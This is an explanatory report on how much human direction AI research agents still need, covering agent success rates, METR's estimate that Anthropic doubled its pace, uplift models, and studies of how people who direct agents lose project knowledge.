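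If researchers had spent all day directing agents, each agent-workday could have received at most 2.6 hours of human attention in August and 1.4 in October. The two figures may not cover exactly the same people and tools, but human time per hour of agent work has very probably fallen.

Growth in agent runtime does not by itself show that the human share of the work has fallen, because a day of runtime is not equivalent to a day of expert work and can include failed attempts, duplicated work and hours of waiting for a model to train. Total runtime also rises when people run more agents, even if no task gets longer. In October, more than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four simultaneous agents. OpenAI's September counts of simultaneous agents included subagents, so a peak of four does not necessarily mean that someone was directing all four.

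Success rates by task length are more informative. The November report estimated how often agents completed delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose a researcher can delegate some work as either one 6-hour task or two 3-hour tasks, and she retries each task until the agent succeeds without help. At October's success rates, the long task would take 2.9 attempts on average, and the two short ones 4.3 in total. The long task would therefore take less of her attention unless each attempt at it needed more than about 1.5 times as much direction as an attempt at a short one. At March's rates, the averages would have been 7.7 and 8.7, so 13% more direction per attempt would have eliminated the saving. These figures assume that repeated attempts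 are independent, which they rarely are. Still, delegating longer tasks seems to have gone from barely to clearly worthwhile in seven months, provided that the direction needed grows more slowly than task length.

The rates also fall more slowly with length than they would if agents had a constant chance of failing in each hour. In that case, an agent that succeeded on 46% of 3-hour tasks would succeed on 21% of 6-hour tasks, but the rate is 35%. Learning within a task could explain this, but so could differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. Watching a training run for six hours may be hardly more difficult than watching it for three. If the longer tasks include a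 lot of monitoring, their success rate will fall slowly even without any learning.

The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. This matters less for measuring the human share than for testing the models, because researchers who delegate better save attention even if the agents have not improved. But that gain would stop once they had found all the suitable tasks.

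The September report contains the main evidence that longer tasks need more direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. The report doesn't distinguish between small interventions, such as a one-line answer about which runs to keep, and large ones, such as an afternoon spent redesigning an experiment. Its success rates come from an AI classifier and leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended research probably has more uncertain outcomes than debugging does, so the success rates may overstate how well agents do on the work that needs the most judgement.

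### The small share of planning

OpenAI also used a classification by Epoch AI to sort the output of agents in its research organisation into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and help with technical problems and monitoring of runs later grew a lot. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

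We would expect this if people kept the decisions that need project context and delegated the rest. The share of text exaggerates the pattern, though, because planning produces little text. The decision to abandon a research direction fits in one sentence, while the code for testing it might fill fifty pages. An agent could influence plans a lot and still write almost no planning text.

Interviews in the November report are better evidence of who supplies the ideas. Researchers still criticised agents' research judgement, and they credited people with all the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These interviews count against treating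 the novel part of the work as constant, but they are too few to show how fast it is shrinking.

Agents now supply some of the context that researchers used to get from colleagues. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal channel for technical support also fell. Knowledge of how a company's infrastructure fails is partly context about the company, and agents can evidently recover much of it from code, logs and documents. But this knowledge applies to many projects, and an agent can learn little from it about why a particular project took the course it did.

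### Work that Claude leads

The share of AI research and development at Anthropic that Claude leads under supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, so people there began handing over much larger pieces of work. The Rundown AI points out that the index behind these figures weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

In one example from the company, Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the engineer can answer in a minute, the example is very close to the first column of the table, where direction doesn't grow with the task. If she first has to retrace the diagnosis to be sure, it is closer to the last column. Either way, the index would count the work as led by Claude.

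Other findings from the same company suggest that direction is becoming more important. Employees were spending more of their sessions with Claude on meta-work, and Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers had begun to give more weight to autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. Both could happen while the human share was falling, because the work people still do fills more of their day as agents take over the rest.

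### When more agent time stops paying

The 1,000-hour example assumes that an agent on a 40-hour task makes as much progress as an expert would in 40 hours. In July 2026, METR proposed a way to test this kind of assumption. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person makes more on larger ones. The budget covers wages, running the AI model and experiments.

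METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six long attempts by AI agents. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which would pay for 20 hours of an expert's time.

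Even if an agent beats a person with the first $1,000, running it again doesn't double the gain. METR explains this with a model of apple picking, in which agents can reach only some of the apples and the first run picks most of those. People can reach more kinds of improvement, so their returns fall more slowly.

In the simplest version of this, an agent finds a 1% improvement for $1,000 and then nothing more, while people need $2,500 for every 1%. The agent's horizon is $2,500, because that is what a person would spend to match that improvement. But it is sensible to stop the agent at $1,000 and pay people from there on, which saves $1,500. Running the agent past $1,000 would reduce the number of briefs but waste the extra money.

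Missing project context can't explain much of the drop in the speedrun, where the goal is fixed and the score is clear. A person may therefore need to step in because the agent has run out of good ideas, even if she briefed it well. Agents would probably have a shorter horizon on a project with a long unwritten history.

METR's estimates also have limits. The cost of human progress is very uncertain, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because the set-up was inefficient. METR also tested agents working alone, whereas the question of human direction concerns agents working with people. A person who gave the agent a new idea each time it ran out might get much further than either could alone. Newer models have probably lengthened the horizon too, since Opus 5.5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on TasteVal. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually stop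 falling faster than people's, and the two curves will then no longer cross.

### Running many agents at once

The speedups in the 1,000-hour example count only the expert's own hours, so the project may not finish sooner by the same factor. If each of the 25 long tasks includes 20 hours of model training and can't begin until the previous one ends, the project takes at least 500 hours from start to finish, even though she spends only 12.5 hours on it. To finish sooner, she would have to run tasks in parallel.

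Economists often allow for the inefficiency of adding workers by raising the number of workers to a power below one. With a power of 0.4, a harsh penalty, 50 times as many workers do the work only about 5 times as fast (50 to the power of 0.4 is 4.8), and doubling the number of workers adds 32% to the speed. With a milder power of 0.7, 50 times as many workers are about 15 times as fast. The penalty applies only to the number of workers, so workers who each think 50 times as fast still do the work 50 times as fast, apart from any waiting for experiments.

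Even the harsh version may overestimate how fast research can go when the number of researchers gets very large. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that such formulas let research go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

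Two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery, so more researchers help only as far as someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this *parallelization technology*, and proposes that the pace of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together. Examples would include a good simulator, which lets engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of agents.

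Once AI has taken over research, the pace of progress depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, progress can accelerate as standard models predict. If it improves more slowly, progress accelerates less or settles at a faster but steady rate. Trammell doesn't estimate which outcome is most likely, but suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents begin to duplicate work.

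Trammell's argument is about fully automated research, but the difficulty arises before research is fully automated if a person has to coordinate the agents. In the invented project, the researcher is the one who knows that two proposed experiments are the same, or that one agent's result has made another's task pointless. With fifty agents, she would have many more such cases to notice.

Unlike new human researchers, new copies of an agent can start with identical contexts and share code and logs without months of onboarding, so one good brief could serve fifty of them. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this when research moves from people to machines. But copies of one model also tend to reason in similar ways, and fifty agents with the same brief would all lack whatever the researcher forgot to include.

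## What speedup has been measured while people still direct the work

If longer tasks and more agents have reduced the human share of AI research, the companies that use agents most should be improving their models faster than they used to. The closest outside look at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Inferring researcher uplift from this overall speedup, and then inferring from that uplift how much of the work people can still be doing, requires several disputed assumptions.

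### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores were for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not ask to try those models itself.

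The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That figure includes unreleased models, which raised it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts it at about 1.7 without the most recent of them.

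The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about task difficulty. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out a very small acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

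METR also drew on interviews and private data. Most of the team judged that the true rate of progress was about twice the old one, and they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounted for 80% of an increase from 1 to 2 times the old rate, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

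Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster.

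In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

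METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So the doubling, if real, happened while people still directed most of the work.

### From researcher uplift to overall speedup

Ryan Greenblatt set out a rough two-step conversion between the two in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* in April 2026.

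The first concerns algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. This takes both researchers and chips for their experiments. If both became ten times as fast, algorithmic progress would go ten times as fast. For other combinations, Greenblatt's best guess is

pace of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

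where 1 stands for the level without AI help. If researchers become five times as fast and experiment compute stays at 1, algorithmic progress goes 5^0.55, or about 2.4, times as fast.

The second step allows for the fact that companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power, which faster researchers don't affect. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so

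overall speedup = 2/3 × pace of algorithmic progress + 1/3

The 2.4 then becomes about 1.9. The next table applies both steps to the limits that Amdahl's law sets for different human shares.

| Human share | Limit on researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

If the need for human context limited researchers to a fivefold uplift, overall AI progress could still be nearly twice as fast. Raising that limit to twentyfold would only about double the overall speedup, because chips would increasingly limit the work.

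The exponents are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3 at his central value, 3.7 at 0.7, and 21 at 0.3. He also doesn't account for the fact that ideas tend to get harder to find.

### Cotra's calculation in reverse

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), published the day after METR's assessment, works in the other direction, from doubled progress to the researcher uplift it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

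The calculation starts from an overall speedup of 2. Training compute had not started growing faster, so all the extra speed has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, they now have to improve 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). If they used to supply half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

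Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which amounts to an exponent of 0.5 on labour, where Greenblatt uses 0.55. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of researcher uplift, so speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 requires an uplift of 4 to 9.

That would be enough to double progress at the start, but faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of progress at the old pace made the next step 1.5 times as hard, and that hiring and new chips just offset this. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, a company has used up fifteen months of ideas instead of six. The extra nine months make each further step about 1.36 times as hard, so researchers must become about 1.8 times faster again to maintain that pace. An uplift that began at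 6.25 (2.5 squared) would have to reach about 11.5.

Cotra makes the same adjustment, though without giving these numbers, and estimates roughly 10, which is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves. Cotra warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The agreement depends on that last step. Without it, Greenblatt's formula converts a 12-fold uplift to a 2.9-fold overall speedup, near the top of the range METR would have found unsurprising. Greenblatt also helped Cotra with the modelling, so the similarity of their methods isn't independent support for either.

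Both calculations assume that each point on the capability index represents the same proportional gain from algorithms or computing power, and that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the trend predicts, an uplift of 3, rather than 5.3, would be enough to double progress under Greenblatt's formula.

### What a tenfold uplift would leave to people

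Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if at most a tenth of the original work still goes at the old speed. A 40-hour week of research would have to take four hours, including every brief, check, meeting and decision that people still handle as slowly as before. People's tasks could fill all four hours only if the agents' work took no time. If agents were 20 times as fast as people, people's tasks could make up at most about 5% of the original 40 hours.

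In one week of the invented project, the researcher wrote three briefs, rejected a false result and argued about chips. She would have to make as much progress in that week as she used to make in ten. That would mean carrying context takes far less time per unit of research than Newman expected when he doubted that any team he led had been more than five times as productive as he was alone.

The inference is weaker if researchers have changed what they do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold uplift is compatible with a human share of up to 32%.

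Another of Anthropic's figures makes a tenfold uplift harder to believe. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Even if that 26% had taken no time at all, the other 74%, which people led or shared with Claude, would have had to go 7.4 times as fast as before to give a tenfold uplift. This assumes that the index weights work by the time it originally took, and Claude's share may have risen by October. A fivefold uplift would have required the other 74% to go only 3.7 times as fast, which is easier to reconcile with work that people still lead.

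How much work people could still be doing also depends on which figure in METR's range is the starting point. The next table uses Greenblatt's formula without Cotra's adjustment for harder ideas. Including that adjustment would raise the uplifts and lower the shares.

| Overall speedup due to AI | Researcher uplift needed | Largest possible human share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 43% |
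| 1.8 | 4.2 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 19% |
| 3 | 12.4 | 8% |

The row for 1.8 combines METR's central judgement with its guess about AI's contribution. If both are right, and work comes in fixed proportions, people were doing at most about a quarter of the original work at the old speed. That would rule out the claim that research output can never more than double while people direct the work. Researcher uplift could still have a permanent limit of 5, since Anthropic may not have reached a limit yet.

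### Twelve times faster, according to staff

The staff figure comes from October, when Anthropic employees answered informal Slack polls by clicking emoji. On average, they said they worked about 12 times as fast with the company's strongest internal model. Brinsa reports that METR regarded the polls as only very loose evidence.

People can become much faster at their tasks without producing much more that matters. One Anthropic researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of building, so people skipped some experiments. With AI's help, they now test far more ideas. Someone who does in an hour what would once have taken two days could honestly report a huge speedup, but she used to skip those experiments because she didn't think they were worth two days.

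METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. If Anthropic's figure of 12 shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 6 to 8, which would still be enough to double overall progress by Greenblatt's formula. This estimate is a guess, because METR surveyed a different group of people.

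Even self-reported gains in value may be too high. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of its measures of value. It was confident that the two whose public work it could see had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others' claims and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed an increase in output rather than in value.

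METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. They may do different work, but they also know that the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The closeness of 12 and 10 shouldn't count for much. The staff figure is about speed, while Cotra's is about the value of researchers' labour and could easily be off by a factor of two.

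### Anthropic's earlier estimates

Anthropic had been publishing self-reported gains for some time before METR became involved. *wunan's shortform* quotes, with some disbelief, a post that gives figures from one earlier system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. Heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. According to METR, the surveys behind the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

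METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the argument had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

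The claim that drew the most criticism was the fourfold productivity uplift reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, based on a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic wrote that this figure matched its own experience of the model. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold.

Greenblatt disputed both numbers. He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what "productivity uplift" meant in the poll, and that the possible meanings are very different:

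- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as useful to the company as they are now;
- how many times larger the company would have to be, without AI, with equally skilled and informed people;
- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- what fraction of the work AI does.

Greenblatt guessed that researcher uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. He found the fraction of work done by AI especially hard to interpret, partly because people may spend a lot of time gaining the context they need to direct AI systems, and it is unclear how to count that time.

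He also thought that a 40-fold uplift would far more than double the pace of progress. His formula gives a pace about 5.4 times as fast, although he trusted it only up to uplifts of about 30. He understood that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, an uplift of around 8 is needed to double the pace.

If the April and October polls measured the same thing, progress had roughly doubled by the time staff reported 12, well before 40. That supports Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's conversion. But Greenblatt's own expectation for 2026, which Mowshowitz reports was a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3, looks too low.

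Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. Brinsa found that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

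The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy had set a doubling as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and in November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

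These later estimates are consistent with METR's, but they come from the same company's data and largely the same people. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### Other causes of the acceleration

One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. A new employee can come to carry project context, so hiring loosens a limit that extra agents may not. If hiring explained most of the acceleration, Anthropic's figures would be consistent with a tight limit on what agents can add without more people. METR's guess of 80% for AI suggests that hiring was not the main cause, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that guess.

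A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger, since the comparison starts from Anthropic's earlier pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, suggested that the model may have used more computing power than the trend would predict, or that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against computing power as an explanation for the whole period. The stronger unreleased models that followed also make a one-time jump less likely, but they don't rule out inflated benchmark scores.

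Most of those benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of them. Research that raises these scores has a clear measure of success, so it is easier to delegate to agents that know little of the project's history. Anthropic could therefore double its pace on the index while work on vaguer problems sped up much less. The index also measures what the finished models can do, so it doesn't directly show how much guidance the agents needed while helping to build them.

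### Why none of the figures isolates context

Even a perfectly measured researcher uplift would leave the role of context open. Under Amdahl's law, all three of these cases give an uplift of exactly 5:

| Human share | Speed of agents on the rest | Uplift now | Uplift with agents 10 times faster still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | unlimited | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 times | 5 | 9.1 |
| 0% | 5 times | 5 | 50 |

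People are already the only limit in the first case and no limit in the last. Part of any human share of the work may also be unrelated to context. People might keep some tasks because the law requires a signature, agents lack taste, or nobody has delegated them yet.

To separate these causes, an experiment would have to vary how much project history agents had while keeping the models, the people and the work the same. Neither METR's assessment nor the staff polls did that, and ordinary productivity trials are getting harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that task time could not be measured reliably when a developer was running several agents at once, as a context carrier directing a team of agents does.

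Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both can be true, because attention can limit how much the company gets from each agent while better agents need less of it. Anthropic redacted METR's details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see whether Anthropic's researchers named the need for human context as one.

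## Whether people who direct agents keep their knowledge of the project

The estimates so far include the hours the context carrier spends briefing, checking and deciding, but they assume she will know the project as well next year as she does now. In the invented project, the researcher recognised the false 8% saving because she had been working on the method herself when the same gain appeared in February. If agents had run the February experiments and she had only skimmed their summary, she might have believed the saving was real.

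### Naur's compiler

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, and that code and documents are secondary. His chief example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and group A gave them the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice.

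In several major cases, group B's proposals for adding the new features did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. They relied on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A saw this immediately and suggested easy solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that additions had made it useless.

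Naur said group A had a *theory* of the program, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone with this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify why the part is as it is, and see how best to change it. Naur thought nobody could write all of this down. Changing a program well depends on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and he thought no set of rules defines that resemblance. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs. Newcomers can't revive it from documents alone, and have to learn the theory by working closely with people who already have it.

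His evidence is a few cases he saw or heard about. They show that capable programmers missed what was in the documents, which is weaker than showing that no reader could have found it. The argument about rules is also less persuasive now, because language models recognise many resemblances that nobody has reduced to rules. But the practical warning applies to anyone who directs agents, because a researcher who reads about code agents wrote is in roughly group B's position on her own project.

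### Bainbridge's operators

Naur's programs died because people left, but people can also lose their knowledge while staying in the same job, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She studied industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong.

An operator needs to know how the process behaves in general. People develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. An operator also needs to know what the process is doing right now. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching the controls may lack both kinds of knowledge when she has to take over, which is usually when something unusual has happened.

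Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were running well because the people monitoring them had once done the work by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. Many people who direct research agents in 2026 likewise learned to do research without them, so some of the speedup measured so far may depend on knowledge that nobody is replacing.

Unlike a plant, a research project seldom needs a response within seconds, so a researcher can usually stop and read for an afternoon, though chips may sit idle while she does. Writing briefs also takes more thought than watching dials. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practice on a simulator. A researcher could similarly do some tasks herself that an agent could have done. That slows the project, but a company might accept the delay so that people can oversee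 its agents.

### Knowledge as a stock

As a project changes, some of what the researcher knows about it stops being true. She learns what is new by doing the work, reading about it and discussing it with colleagues. Faster agents make her knowledge go out of date sooner, and if they do the work she used to learn from, she also learns more slowly.

Suppose that each week 2% of what she knows goes out of date, and that she learns 18% of what she doesn't yet know. These numbers are invented. Her knowledge settles at 90% of the project context, where she loses 1.8 percentage points a week and gains 1.8. In general,

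share of context held = renewal rate / (renewal rate + staleness rate)

| Case | Goes stale each week | Share of the gap she fills each week | Context she ends up holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 2% | 18% | 90% |
| Project changes 5 times as fast | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| The same, and she learns half as fast | 10% | 9% | 47% |
| The same, but she learns 5 times as fast | 10% | 90% | 90% |

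The loss takes time to appear. In the third case, she would still hold 66% after four weeks and 50% after three months. If her company measured output in the first few weeks, it would record the benefit of the agents while she was still using what she had learned before she began directing them.

Before agents, researchers learned most of what they knew about a project by working on it, so the learning took no extra time. Once agents do the work, keeping up becomes a separate task and adds to the work left for humans. Suppose a researcher needs two hours to absorb what used to be a week's progress. At ten times the old pace, keeping up takes 20 hours a week, and at twenty times it takes her full 40-hour week. The speedup therefore couldn't exceed 20 times, even if she could delegate everything else.

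These figures may be too pessimistic. If agents test twenty explanations overnight and rule out nineteen, the researcher mostly needs to know about the remaining one, so speeding up the project may not make her knowledge go stale proportionally faster. The model also weights every fact equally, but someone who holds 64% of the context may well hold the most important parts.

Nobody has measured how quickly people lose or renew their knowledge of a research project when agents do much of the work. It is also unknown how much doing, reading and discussion each contribute to the renewal, and how quickly decisions get worse as knowledge declines. Usage logs are little help because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, they show people using abilities they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. Interviews could mislead too, because someone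 may give a coherent account of how the work went without being able to explain the result. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) therefore assesses the account and the explanation separately.

Software engineers have begun to call this shortfall in knowledge *cognitive debt*. One practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) regards it as a human problem that AI amplifies, and teams lost track of their systems long before agents existed. Little evidence supports most remedies. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

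### What people learn when AI does the work

Short experiments have measured part of how people renew their knowledge. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

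The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01) and was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group was not significantly faster. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think people probably learned by resolving those errors on their own.

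They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
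| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or able ones might have scored well anyway. Still, using AI evidently doesn't prevent learning if people keep trying to understand what it produces. Those who handed everything over to the AI finished only about three and a half minutes sooner than the group without it.

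Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what people knew about their own code, which is closer to project context than a general skill like knowing Trio. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their files, and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The students then answered twelve questions about their work, with most of the code hidden from them, and extended it without the agent.

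The students with the agent built better pages but understood them much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did slightly better at extending the code, but this advantage reversed once Balepur and colleagues controlled for their having started from more complete pages. Students who pasted in the instructions as prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least. With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as experts', so a manager who saw only the output could not have told who understood it.

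*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes a task that more closely resembles a context carrier's checking. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of Java by hand and produced another with a chatbot. The experimenters then planted errors in both. On average, participants checked the code they had written by hand 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in it. The difference was modest, but each piece of code was a single method that they had finished shortly before. Smaller studies reviewed in the paper had mixed results. One, with 21 participants, found no major difference in understanding between people who had used AI and those who had not.

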